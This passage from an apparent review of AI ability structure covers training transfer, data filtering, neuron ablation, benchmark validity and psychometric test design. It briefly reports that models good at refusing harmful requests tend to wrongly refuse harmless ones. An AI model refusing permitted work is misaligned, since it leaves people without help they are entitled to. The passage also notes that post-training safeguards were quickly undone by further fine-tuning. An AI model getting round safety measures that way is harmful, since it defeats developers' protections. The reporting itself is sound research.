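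An experiment on a model that could already reason step by step supports this reading. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, each on 40,000 problems in either mathematics, programming or knowledge-heavy subjects such as law and medicine. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost an average of 1.8 points elsewhere, with a gain in programming and a clear loss on the knowledge-heavy tests. When they repeated the mathematics training with a Llama model, scores outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points, so even the direction of the side effect depended on the starting model.

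The copy trained on knowledge-heavy problems improved at mathematics but got worse at knowledge-heavy problems. Hu and colleagues suggest that loosely structured reasoning is a "conceptual superset" of structured reasoning. A simpler explanation is that they had removed pure fact-recall questions from the training problems, so practice could improve the careful reasoning that helps in mathematics without teaching the facts needed for medical and legal tests.

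*REASONING GYM* (2025) also suggests that training can improve abilities outside the subject practised. Models trained on algorithmic tasks improved by 29.1% in algebra and 22.3% in geometry, which could be near transfer. Models trained on games improved by 21.8% in algebra, even though they did poorly at the games.

The source of the training can matter more than its subject. In distillation, a smaller model (the student) learns to imitate a stronger one (the teacher). *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found that distillation on programming or science questions alone generally improved mathematics. The choice of subject made little difference when the teacher and student had the same origin, but switching to a teacher of a different origin made a larger difference. In such cases, the student may be learning the teacher's general way of working, which isn't the same as one ability raising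 another.

Training a model on one subject can also lower its score in another. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, and its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%, about the level of guessing. When they reversed the order, the model reached 40.8% in science. The later training had overwritten what the model learned earlier, or perhaps only its habit of answering in the right format. Neither correlations across finished models nor a single round of training would reveal this effect.

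A model can also develop mathematical skill with few other abilities. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) skipped the usual training on general text and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model only on mathematics questions with worked answers. It scored 74.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 90.1% for a version that had the general training first. The training set excluded questions that closely resembled the test's, but the two still had much in common, so the result may not extend to unfamiliar kinds of mathematics.

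### Leaving a subject out of the training data

Developers can also keep a model from acquiring an ability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material on potentially dangerous biology. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage.

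The filtered models did no better than chance on a test of this biology that didn't show the answer options. Their scores on general knowledge outside biology, reading comprehension and common sense did not appear to drop. This is a single dissociation, not a double one, because the researchers didn't also remove another subject while leaving the biology in.

A low score could also mean that a model has the knowledge but no longer shows it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training the filtered models further on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material, and the models still resisted regaining the knowledge. By contrast, safeguards that other developers add after training failed quickly when the models were trained further on unrelated encyclopaedia articles, which suggests that these safeguards had only hidden the knowledge.

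The filtered models could still answer biology questions when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Filtering had reduced their knowledge of the subject without removing their ability to read about it.

The test's format affected the result. On the original multiple-choice version, which has four options per question, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. Without that step, a model that had lost all its biology knowledge could have scored as if it had kept much of it.

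Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, applied the same idea to hacking in a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the middle stage of training and from reinforcement learning. The model scored 81.0% on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, versus 90.5% for a version trained without these measures. The share of failures doubled, but the model kept most of the ability. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the new model still beat its predecessor.

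The effect may be smaller partly because hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming, which Moonshot says it kept, whereas little can substitute for the facts of a branch of biology. But Moonshot's filtering may also have been less complete. O'Brien and colleagues filtered all the text their models were trained on, while a model exposed to cyberattack material in the first stage of training could keep what it learned there. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the hacking score comes from general programming ability.

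### Disabling parts of a network

The closest parallel to a brain injury is ablation, which means disabling part of a finished network. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. The method has four steps:

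1. Write pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.
2. Run both through the model and score each neuron (a small unit of the network). The score is the difference in the neuron's activity between the two problems, multiplied by how strongly the answer depends on that neuron.
3. Select the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores for the task.
4. Give the model a different task, replace those neurons' activity with the values from the other version of each problem, and measure how far accuracy falls.

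The table shows the average fall, in percentage points, when the second task came from the same domain and when it came from another:

| Neurons disabled | Same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | below 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Averaged over all pairs of tasks, the fall was 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 points across domains. The within-domain figure depends heavily on formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and so supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. Counting the four domains equally gives a within-domain fall of about 19 points, still several times the fall across domains.

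Language and physical reasoning show a clear double dissociation. Without their language neurons, the models made grammatical errors but mostly reasoned as before. They reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences when they lacked their physical reasoning neurons.

Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary, which could by itself make them use the same neurons. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, an older model that represents word meanings but can't do the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 used different neurons for language than for the other tasks, but it didn't use distinct neurons for each of the three kinds of reasoning, so shared words alone don't produce the full pattern.

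The method is much better at finding separate parts than shared ones. Both 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 require the model to read the prompt, recognise an addition and produce a number. Neurons that do this work with equal activity on both problems score zero in step 2 and aren't selected. The experiment would therefore mostly miss a resource that all 46 tasks used in the same way. The small fall across domains is good evidence that the selected neurons are specialised, but it doesn't measure how much the domains have in common.

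The four domains match brain networks, but Han and colleagues note that many of their tasks have never been tested in brain scanners, so some of the match is a well-founded guess. The grouping also fits the training experiments imperfectly. Mathematics, code and logic share a domain. Mathematics training helped programming in Hu and colleagues' study but did little for logic in Yang and colleagues' study. Although the two studies used different models and tests, two tasks that share neurons need not improve together.

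Another intervention removes the signals inside a model that mark which language it is working in. *When Less Language is More* (2025) did this with models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters in 11 languages and reports that it improved their reasoning across languages. This separates reasoning from the choice of language, such as Chinese or English, but doesn't show that reasoning is separate from grammar.

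### Shared and separate parts in one system

Transfer and selective loss are compatible. Suppose a model answers correctly only when it understands the question and also has the subject knowledge to answer it. It understands 80% of all questions, and has the knowledge for 50% of the mathematics questions and 75% of the biology questions. Its scores are the products of these figures, and a change to either part gives a different result:

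| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40% | 60% |
| Understanding raised to 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Biology knowledge cut to 25% | 40% | 20% |

A researcher who improved a model's understanding would see both scores rise and might infer a single general ability. If the researcher instead removed its biology knowledge, only one score would fall, and they might infer that the abilities are unrelated. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resemble the last row, since they lacked biology knowledge but could still understand a passage about biology.

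The experiments used only text and have not covered vision or long-term memory. Every task in the ablation study was to produce the next piece of text after a prompt. Most of the single-subject training used models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, which may have less room for several subjects than the largest models do, and so may show more conflict between subjects.

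## How to test the structure in AI systems

Most evidence on ability structure in AI models comes from benchmarks that different groups wrote for their own purposes and that researchers sorted into ability classes afterwards. A weak class structure could therefore mean that AI abilities are not very distinct or that the benchmarks measure them badly. To find out which is true, a team has to choose the abilities first, then build the tests, select the models and plan the analysis around them.

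### What goes wrong with existing benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with the capability (such as reasoning or knowledge) or safety concept (such as bias) it was supposed to measure. For capabilities, models' rankings on two benchmarks with different labels often correlated as strongly as their rankings on two with the same label. Summarisation was the only capability whose benchmarks formed a separate group.

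In a further analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format raised the correlation between two benchmarks by about 0.28, and a shared concept raised it by 0.14. The formats were multiple choice, written answers compared with a key, and answers judged by another language model. When the researchers distinguished only between benchmarks judged by a language model and all the others, the effect of format rose to 0.53 and the effect of concept disappeared.

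These results don't show that AI abilities lack classes, because the collection didn't include every concept in every format. The researchers also didn't adjust for the general factor, but they suggest doing so in future work.

*Measuring What Matters* (2025) reviews 445 benchmarks. According to Zhu, only 53.4% of them came with any evidence that they measured the intended ability.

### Stating what the classes predict

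Suppose a team chooses four classes: factual knowledge, mathematics, visual processing and social reasoning. Before testing, the team should describe each class well enough for different people to write tests of it, and record which correlations it expects to be highest. Otherwise researchers can explain almost any pattern after they see it.

Predictions are most useful where two theories disagree. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues and Google DeepMind's researchers disagree about planning. If planning belongs with reasoning, planning tests should correlate more strongly with tests of deduction than with tests of resisting habits. If it is an executive function, like resisting habits, the reverse should hold.

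A nomological network, as the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl used the term in 1955, is a set of stated relations between an ability, other abilities and observable scores. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that AI researchers should define such a network before they write any benchmark. They would then write benchmarks for narrow tasks, check whether the correlations between the scores match the network, and change either the benchmarks or the network if they don't.

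The psychologist Denny Borsboom sets a stricter standard, under which a test measures an ability only if the ability exists and causes the scores. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too demanding for language models, since research on their inner workings has mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition. A network of related abilities avoids the problem because it defines reasoning by its relations to the other abilities.

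Freiesleben's example predicts that reasoning correlates with working memory and is independent of emotional intelligence. The second prediction would probably fail even in people, because nearly all human abilities correlate positively. A usable network should predict which correlations are higher than others, not which are zero.

A network also needs a theory, and no established theory describes how abilities are organised in AI systems. Freiesleben proposes starting with the CHC taxonomy, because people will understand a word such as "reasoning" in its human sense, but acknowledges that CHC is a theory of human cognition. If the scores contradict the network, either the theory or the benchmarks could be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, since their design is still immature. That is a sensible start, but a team that always blames the benchmarks can never discover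 that AI abilities are organised differently from human ones.

The objection is a good reason not to assume in advance that CHC is right. It is less of a problem for the design described here, which needs only rival groupings that predict different correlations, as in the planning example.

### Eight scores and 28 correlations

Each class needs at least three tests, because two tests give only one correlation from which to estimate two loadings. Four classes are better than three, because a general factor will nearly always reproduce the correlations among three. Four classes have six correlations, so a general factor with four loadings can fail to reproduce them.

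Each class also needs at least two formats, such as multiple choice and a short written answer that a program checks against a key. The questions should differ between formats, because a model that had memorised some shared questions would score higher in both, and that alone would make the two scores correlate. With four classes, two formats and three tests for each combination, there are 24 tests.

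Averaging the three tests for each combination of class and format gives eight scores, with 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 correlations between them. Four of these are between scores for the same class in different formats. The four classes form six pairs, so 12 correlations are between different classes in the same format, and another 12 are between scores that differ in both class and format.

Two scores correlate to the extent that they share sources of variance. Suppose a general factor accounts for 60% of the variance in each of the eight scores. The table shows the correlations to expect if the class accounts for another 12% and the format for 5%, if the format accounts for 12% and the class for nothing, and if neither has any effect:

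| Pair of scores | Number | Distinct classes | Format effect only | General factor only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same class, different format | 4 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Different class, same format | 12 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Different class, different format | 12 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Distinct classes therefore produce the order in the third column, with the four same-class correlations at the top. The six pairs of classes should also rank in roughly the same order in both formats. If mathematics correlates most strongly with visual processing in multiple choice but with knowledge in written answers, the pattern of correlations between classes depends on the format.

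Chance can easily change this order. With 100 independent models, if the true correlation is 0.72, the measured one will fall between 0.67 and 0.77 about two times in three. If the true correlation is 0.65, the range is 0.59 to 0.71. The team should therefore compare the averages of the three groups and calculate a margin of error for the differences.

### Choosing the models

Near-copies of a model should count once. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) grouped 148 leading models into 96 families by the beginning of their names and kept the highest-scoring model from each. This lowered the estimated number of dimensions in the scores from 4.80 to 4.33. But grouping by name misses models that one company built on another's. Keeping the highest scorer also favours lucky results, so a rule that ignores scores, such as keeping the first release, is safer.

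Desai and colleagues kept all their models but drew whole families at random with replacement, recalculated the correlations, and repeated this many times. The spread of the results gives the margin of error. A family of twenty models enters or leaves each sample as a unit, so the similarity of its members doesn't make the result look more certain than it is.

The team should record every model's size, release date and developer, and report the correlations with and without adjusting for these factors. It should also include some weaker models to keep the scores spread out. Desai and colleagues excluded four benchmarks on which the best and median models scored almost the same. The team should leave such benchmarks out of the correlations but still report their scores, which show that models have the ability.

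It is also unclear what larger population the models represent, as Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a paper against using human tests on AI. A team can at least define its population in advance, for example as every model that a developer trained from scratch in a given two-year period, and limit its conclusions to that group.

### Rival structures fixed in advance

Exploratory factor analysis lets every test load on every factor and leaves the researcher to interpret the result. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher fixes some loadings at zero beforehand, so that a mathematics test can depend on a mathematics factor but not on a visual one. This method suits the design better because it tests a proposed structure, which can turn out to be wrong.

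The team would compare four structures on the 24 tests. The third column counts the numbers that each has to estimate, and the last applies a common rule of thumb of at least five models for each of them:

| Structure | Assumption | Numbers to estimate | Models needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | Tests share only a general factor | 48 | 240 |
| Correlated classes | Four class factors correlate in any way | 54 | 270 |
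| Higher-order | A general factor explains the correlations between classes | 52 | 260 |
| Bifactor | General and class factors affect each test separately | 72 | 360 |

Allowing for format effects adds more numbers to estimate in each structure. Few samples of distinct AI models are large enough for this. Fitting the eight averaged scores instead requires a more manageable sample. If the two scores for each class depend equally on that class's factor, the bifactor structure has 20 numbers to estimate (eight general loadings, four class loadings and eight remainders), which requires about 100 models.

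With too few models, the results can be meaningless. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* estimated 4.74 dimensions from the scores of 19 models on seven groups of tasks, but the estimate fell outside its margin of error of 3.10 to 4.60. Parallel analysis of the same data found no factors.

Researchers often judge a structure by how well it fits the observed correlations. According to Kearns, an excellent fit requires a comparative fit index of at least 0.95 and an error index called RMSEA of at most 0.06. Ilić and Gignac's final structure had values of 0.984 and 0.089, so it met only the first standard. Structures with more adjustable parameters also fit more easily, which favours the bifactor structure even when it is wrong.

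The structures should therefore also predict scores that the team didn't use to fit them. The team can hold out one test at a time and then a whole class. If the remaining classes predict the held-out class almost perfectly, that class adds little information.

Zhu suggests similar checks for anyone who introduces a benchmark. They test whether the benchmark forms a separate factor, and whether several factors predict its scores better than one average does. In Zhu's reading, a benchmark that passes both checks measures something new. If only the prediction improves, the benchmark shares some structure with the others that the average misses. If it passes neither, it measures the general improvement in models again. These checks need related benchmarks in the battery, so a benchmark for an entirely new ability has to predict something outside the battery, such as job performance.

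As a last check, the team fixes the loadings and tests whether the old structure still describes models released afterwards. Desai and colleagues analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately and reached similar conclusions, although each half had only about 27 models. Publishing the whole plan before collecting any scores would let others verify that the team hadn't changed it to suit the results.

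### Analysing single questions

The team can also apply item response theory, which analyses the answers to single questions instead of total scores. In its simplest version, the Rasch model,

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

This is the formula Ho and colleagues applied to whole benchmarks, with the slope fixed at 1. Researchers estimate the abilities and difficulties from a table of right and wrong answers. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 12% chance at difficulty 3.

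A second version gives each question its own slope, called its discrimination. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes this as how sharply the question separates nearby levels of ability. If a model's ability is 1 unit above a question's difficulty, its chance of answering correctly is 88% when discrimination is 2 and 62% when it is 0.5. Questions with very low discrimination add mostly noise, so the team can replace them after a trial run.

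Both versions assume a single ability. As *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out, a model with higher ability then has a higher predicted chance of answering correctly on every question. Ability classes would break this rule, because one model could be better at mathematics and another at visual puzzles. The paper's own method places each model and each question in a shared space and includes the distance between the model and the question in the formula. This could reveal groups of questions that nobody predicted.

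Desai and colleagues used the Rasch model to test pairs of benchmarks. They hid 20% of the answers and predicted them first with a single ability for both benchmarks, then with a separate ability for each. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate abilities improved the prediction by 0.016 for reasoning pairs, 0.002 for knowledge pairs and 0.011 for mixed pairs. The mixed pairs should have gained the most if reasoning and knowledge were distinct abilities.

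The method did detect a difference between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. Using separate abilities improved the prediction by 0.062 for pairs with one of each kind, compared with 0.021 and 0.010 for pairs of the same kind. But models that are good at refusing harmful requests tend to wrongly refuse harmless ones, and a single ability can't describe this opposition. The method could still miss classes that correlate at 0.7.

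Item response theory also assumes that once ability is known, success on one question gives no information about success on another. Five questions about the same passage violate this assumption, because a model that misreads the passage may get all five wrong. Treating them as five separate pieces of evidence makes the ability estimate look more precise than it is. The team can score the five together or add a factor for the passage.

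### Whether a test measures the same thing in people and models

Sühr and colleagues compare giving a human test to an AI system with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the arm has no pulse. A test has measurement invariance if people and models with the same ability have the same chance of each score. In a simple version,

score = starting level + loading × ability + remainder

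and invariance requires these terms to be the same for both groups. The team can check this in steps. It gives the same tests to people and models and fits the same structure to each group. It then requires equal loadings, and finally equal starting levels as well. If the fit becomes clearly worse at any step, the test fails that part of the check.

Equal loadings are necessary for claiming that AI models have the same ability classes as people, and equal starting levels are necessary for claiming that a model has reached a human level. Suppose the other tests in a battery put people and models on a common scale, and one test has a loading of 10 in both groups. People of average ability score 50 on it, but models of the same ability score 70, perhaps because they have seen similar questions. A person who scores 70 is two standard deviations above average, so treating the two scores as equivalent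 would overstate the model's ability by that amount, even though the correlations are unaffected.

The team can also check whether each question measures the same thing in people and models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) examines whether a translated question becomes harder or easier than expected, after allowing for some languages being harder for models overall. The same check works for comparing people with models. If a question is much easier for models than their overall ability predicts, it probably measures something different in them than in people.

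Existing evidence suggests that many questions would fail. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that language models reproduce the human order of difficulty much better in some subjects and tests than in others. On a Brazilian national examination with 1,031 questions, ten language models systematically underestimated the difficulty. In the neuropsychological tests by Haznitrama and colleagues, only two of ten models had difficulty with the same versions as people did.

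A reliable test can still fail to measure what it is meant to measure. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a study in which three language models took a standard personality questionnaire. The models tended to agree with statements and also with their opposites. Their answers were consistent enough to look reliable, but did not show the structure found in people's answers.

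Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and design new ones. Their case is strongest for personality questionnaires, which have no right answers. An ability test that failed the check would be ruled out for particular comparisons, and one that passed would remain useful. But the check needs large samples, and with only 100 models it may miss a real difference.

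The team should also test invariance between models by comparing loadings between groups of models, such as older and newer ones, because a higher score may not reflect greater general intelligence. MMLU, a large set of exam questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so in a simple average over all the questions, a ten-point gain in law counts almost six times as much as the same gain in chemistry. Sühr and colleagues argue that training a model on law to raise its score would not make it more generally intelligent.

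### Tools, leaked questions and repeated runs

A bare model is the trained network given only the question. A system may also include web search, a calculator and software that manages long tasks. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend testing the system, but they concede that the intelligence credited to a model would then depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

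Tools can also create a false ability class. Suppose scores on two tests are uncorrelated among models without tools, and each test has a standard deviation of 5 points. If half the models have a tool that adds 20 points to both scores, the tool adds a variance of 100 to each test, and the correlation becomes 100 ÷ (100 + 25) = 0.8. The team should test each model without tools where the developer allows it, and again with one fixed set of tools. The first set of scores is better for studying the ability classes, and the second is better for judging what a system can do.

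Leaked questions cause a similar problem. Gignac and Szodorai require the tasks to be new to the system, because success on practised tasks shows achievement or expertise, not intelligence. Suppose two models can each solve 60% of unseen questions in both law and mathematics, but one has memorised a fifth of the questions on each test. It will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68%, on both, and the extra eight points will strengthen the correlation between the subjects. The team should write new questions after the models' training data ends and compare scores on them with scores on public questions of similar difficulty. A model that does unusually better on the public questions has probably seen them.

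AI systems can give very different answers when they repeat a task, especially one with many steps. Averaging several runs reduces the error this causes in scores. If scores from any two runs correlate at 0.7, the average of five runs has a reliability of (5 × 0.7) ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.7), or 0.92. Repeating the same questions can't remove errors from the choice of questions or the wording of the prompt, so testers should vary both.

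### What each outcome would imply

Correlations can show whether abilities form classes, but general intelligence in the sense of breadth depends on the level a system reaches in each class.

| Outcome | Abilities form classes | General intelligence contains the specific abilities |
|---|---|---|
| All correlations are positive and highest within classes, and the classes predict new tests and later models | Strong evidence for classes under a general factor | A high general score makes each ability more likely but guarantees none |
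| Classes improve predictions but don't form separate factors | Weak evidence for classes; more tests or models could settle it | A single score misses some differences between models |
| All 28 correlations are about equal, and one factor predicts new tests just as well | No evidence of separate classes among these models | One score predicts a model's rank on every test, but not whether it reaches a useful level |
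| Correlations are highest within formats | Undecided, because the scores mostly reflect format | Undecided, for the same reason |
| Correlations are high within classes and near zero between them | Strong evidence for classes | No common factor exists to contain anything; breadth requires a check of every class |
| Classes are distinct but differ from the human ones | Evidence for classes, but against using CHC to define them | A list of human abilities may count one AI ability twice and miss others |
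| Classes disappear after adjustment for size, date and developer | The classes may only reflect how developers built the models | No effect, because each system still has the same abilities |
| Every model passes all the tests of one class | No evidence, because the scores don't vary | Every model has this ability at the level tested |
| One system reaches the required level in every class, on tests that pass the invariance checks | No evidence, because one system has no correlations | True of that system in the sense of breadth, up to that level |
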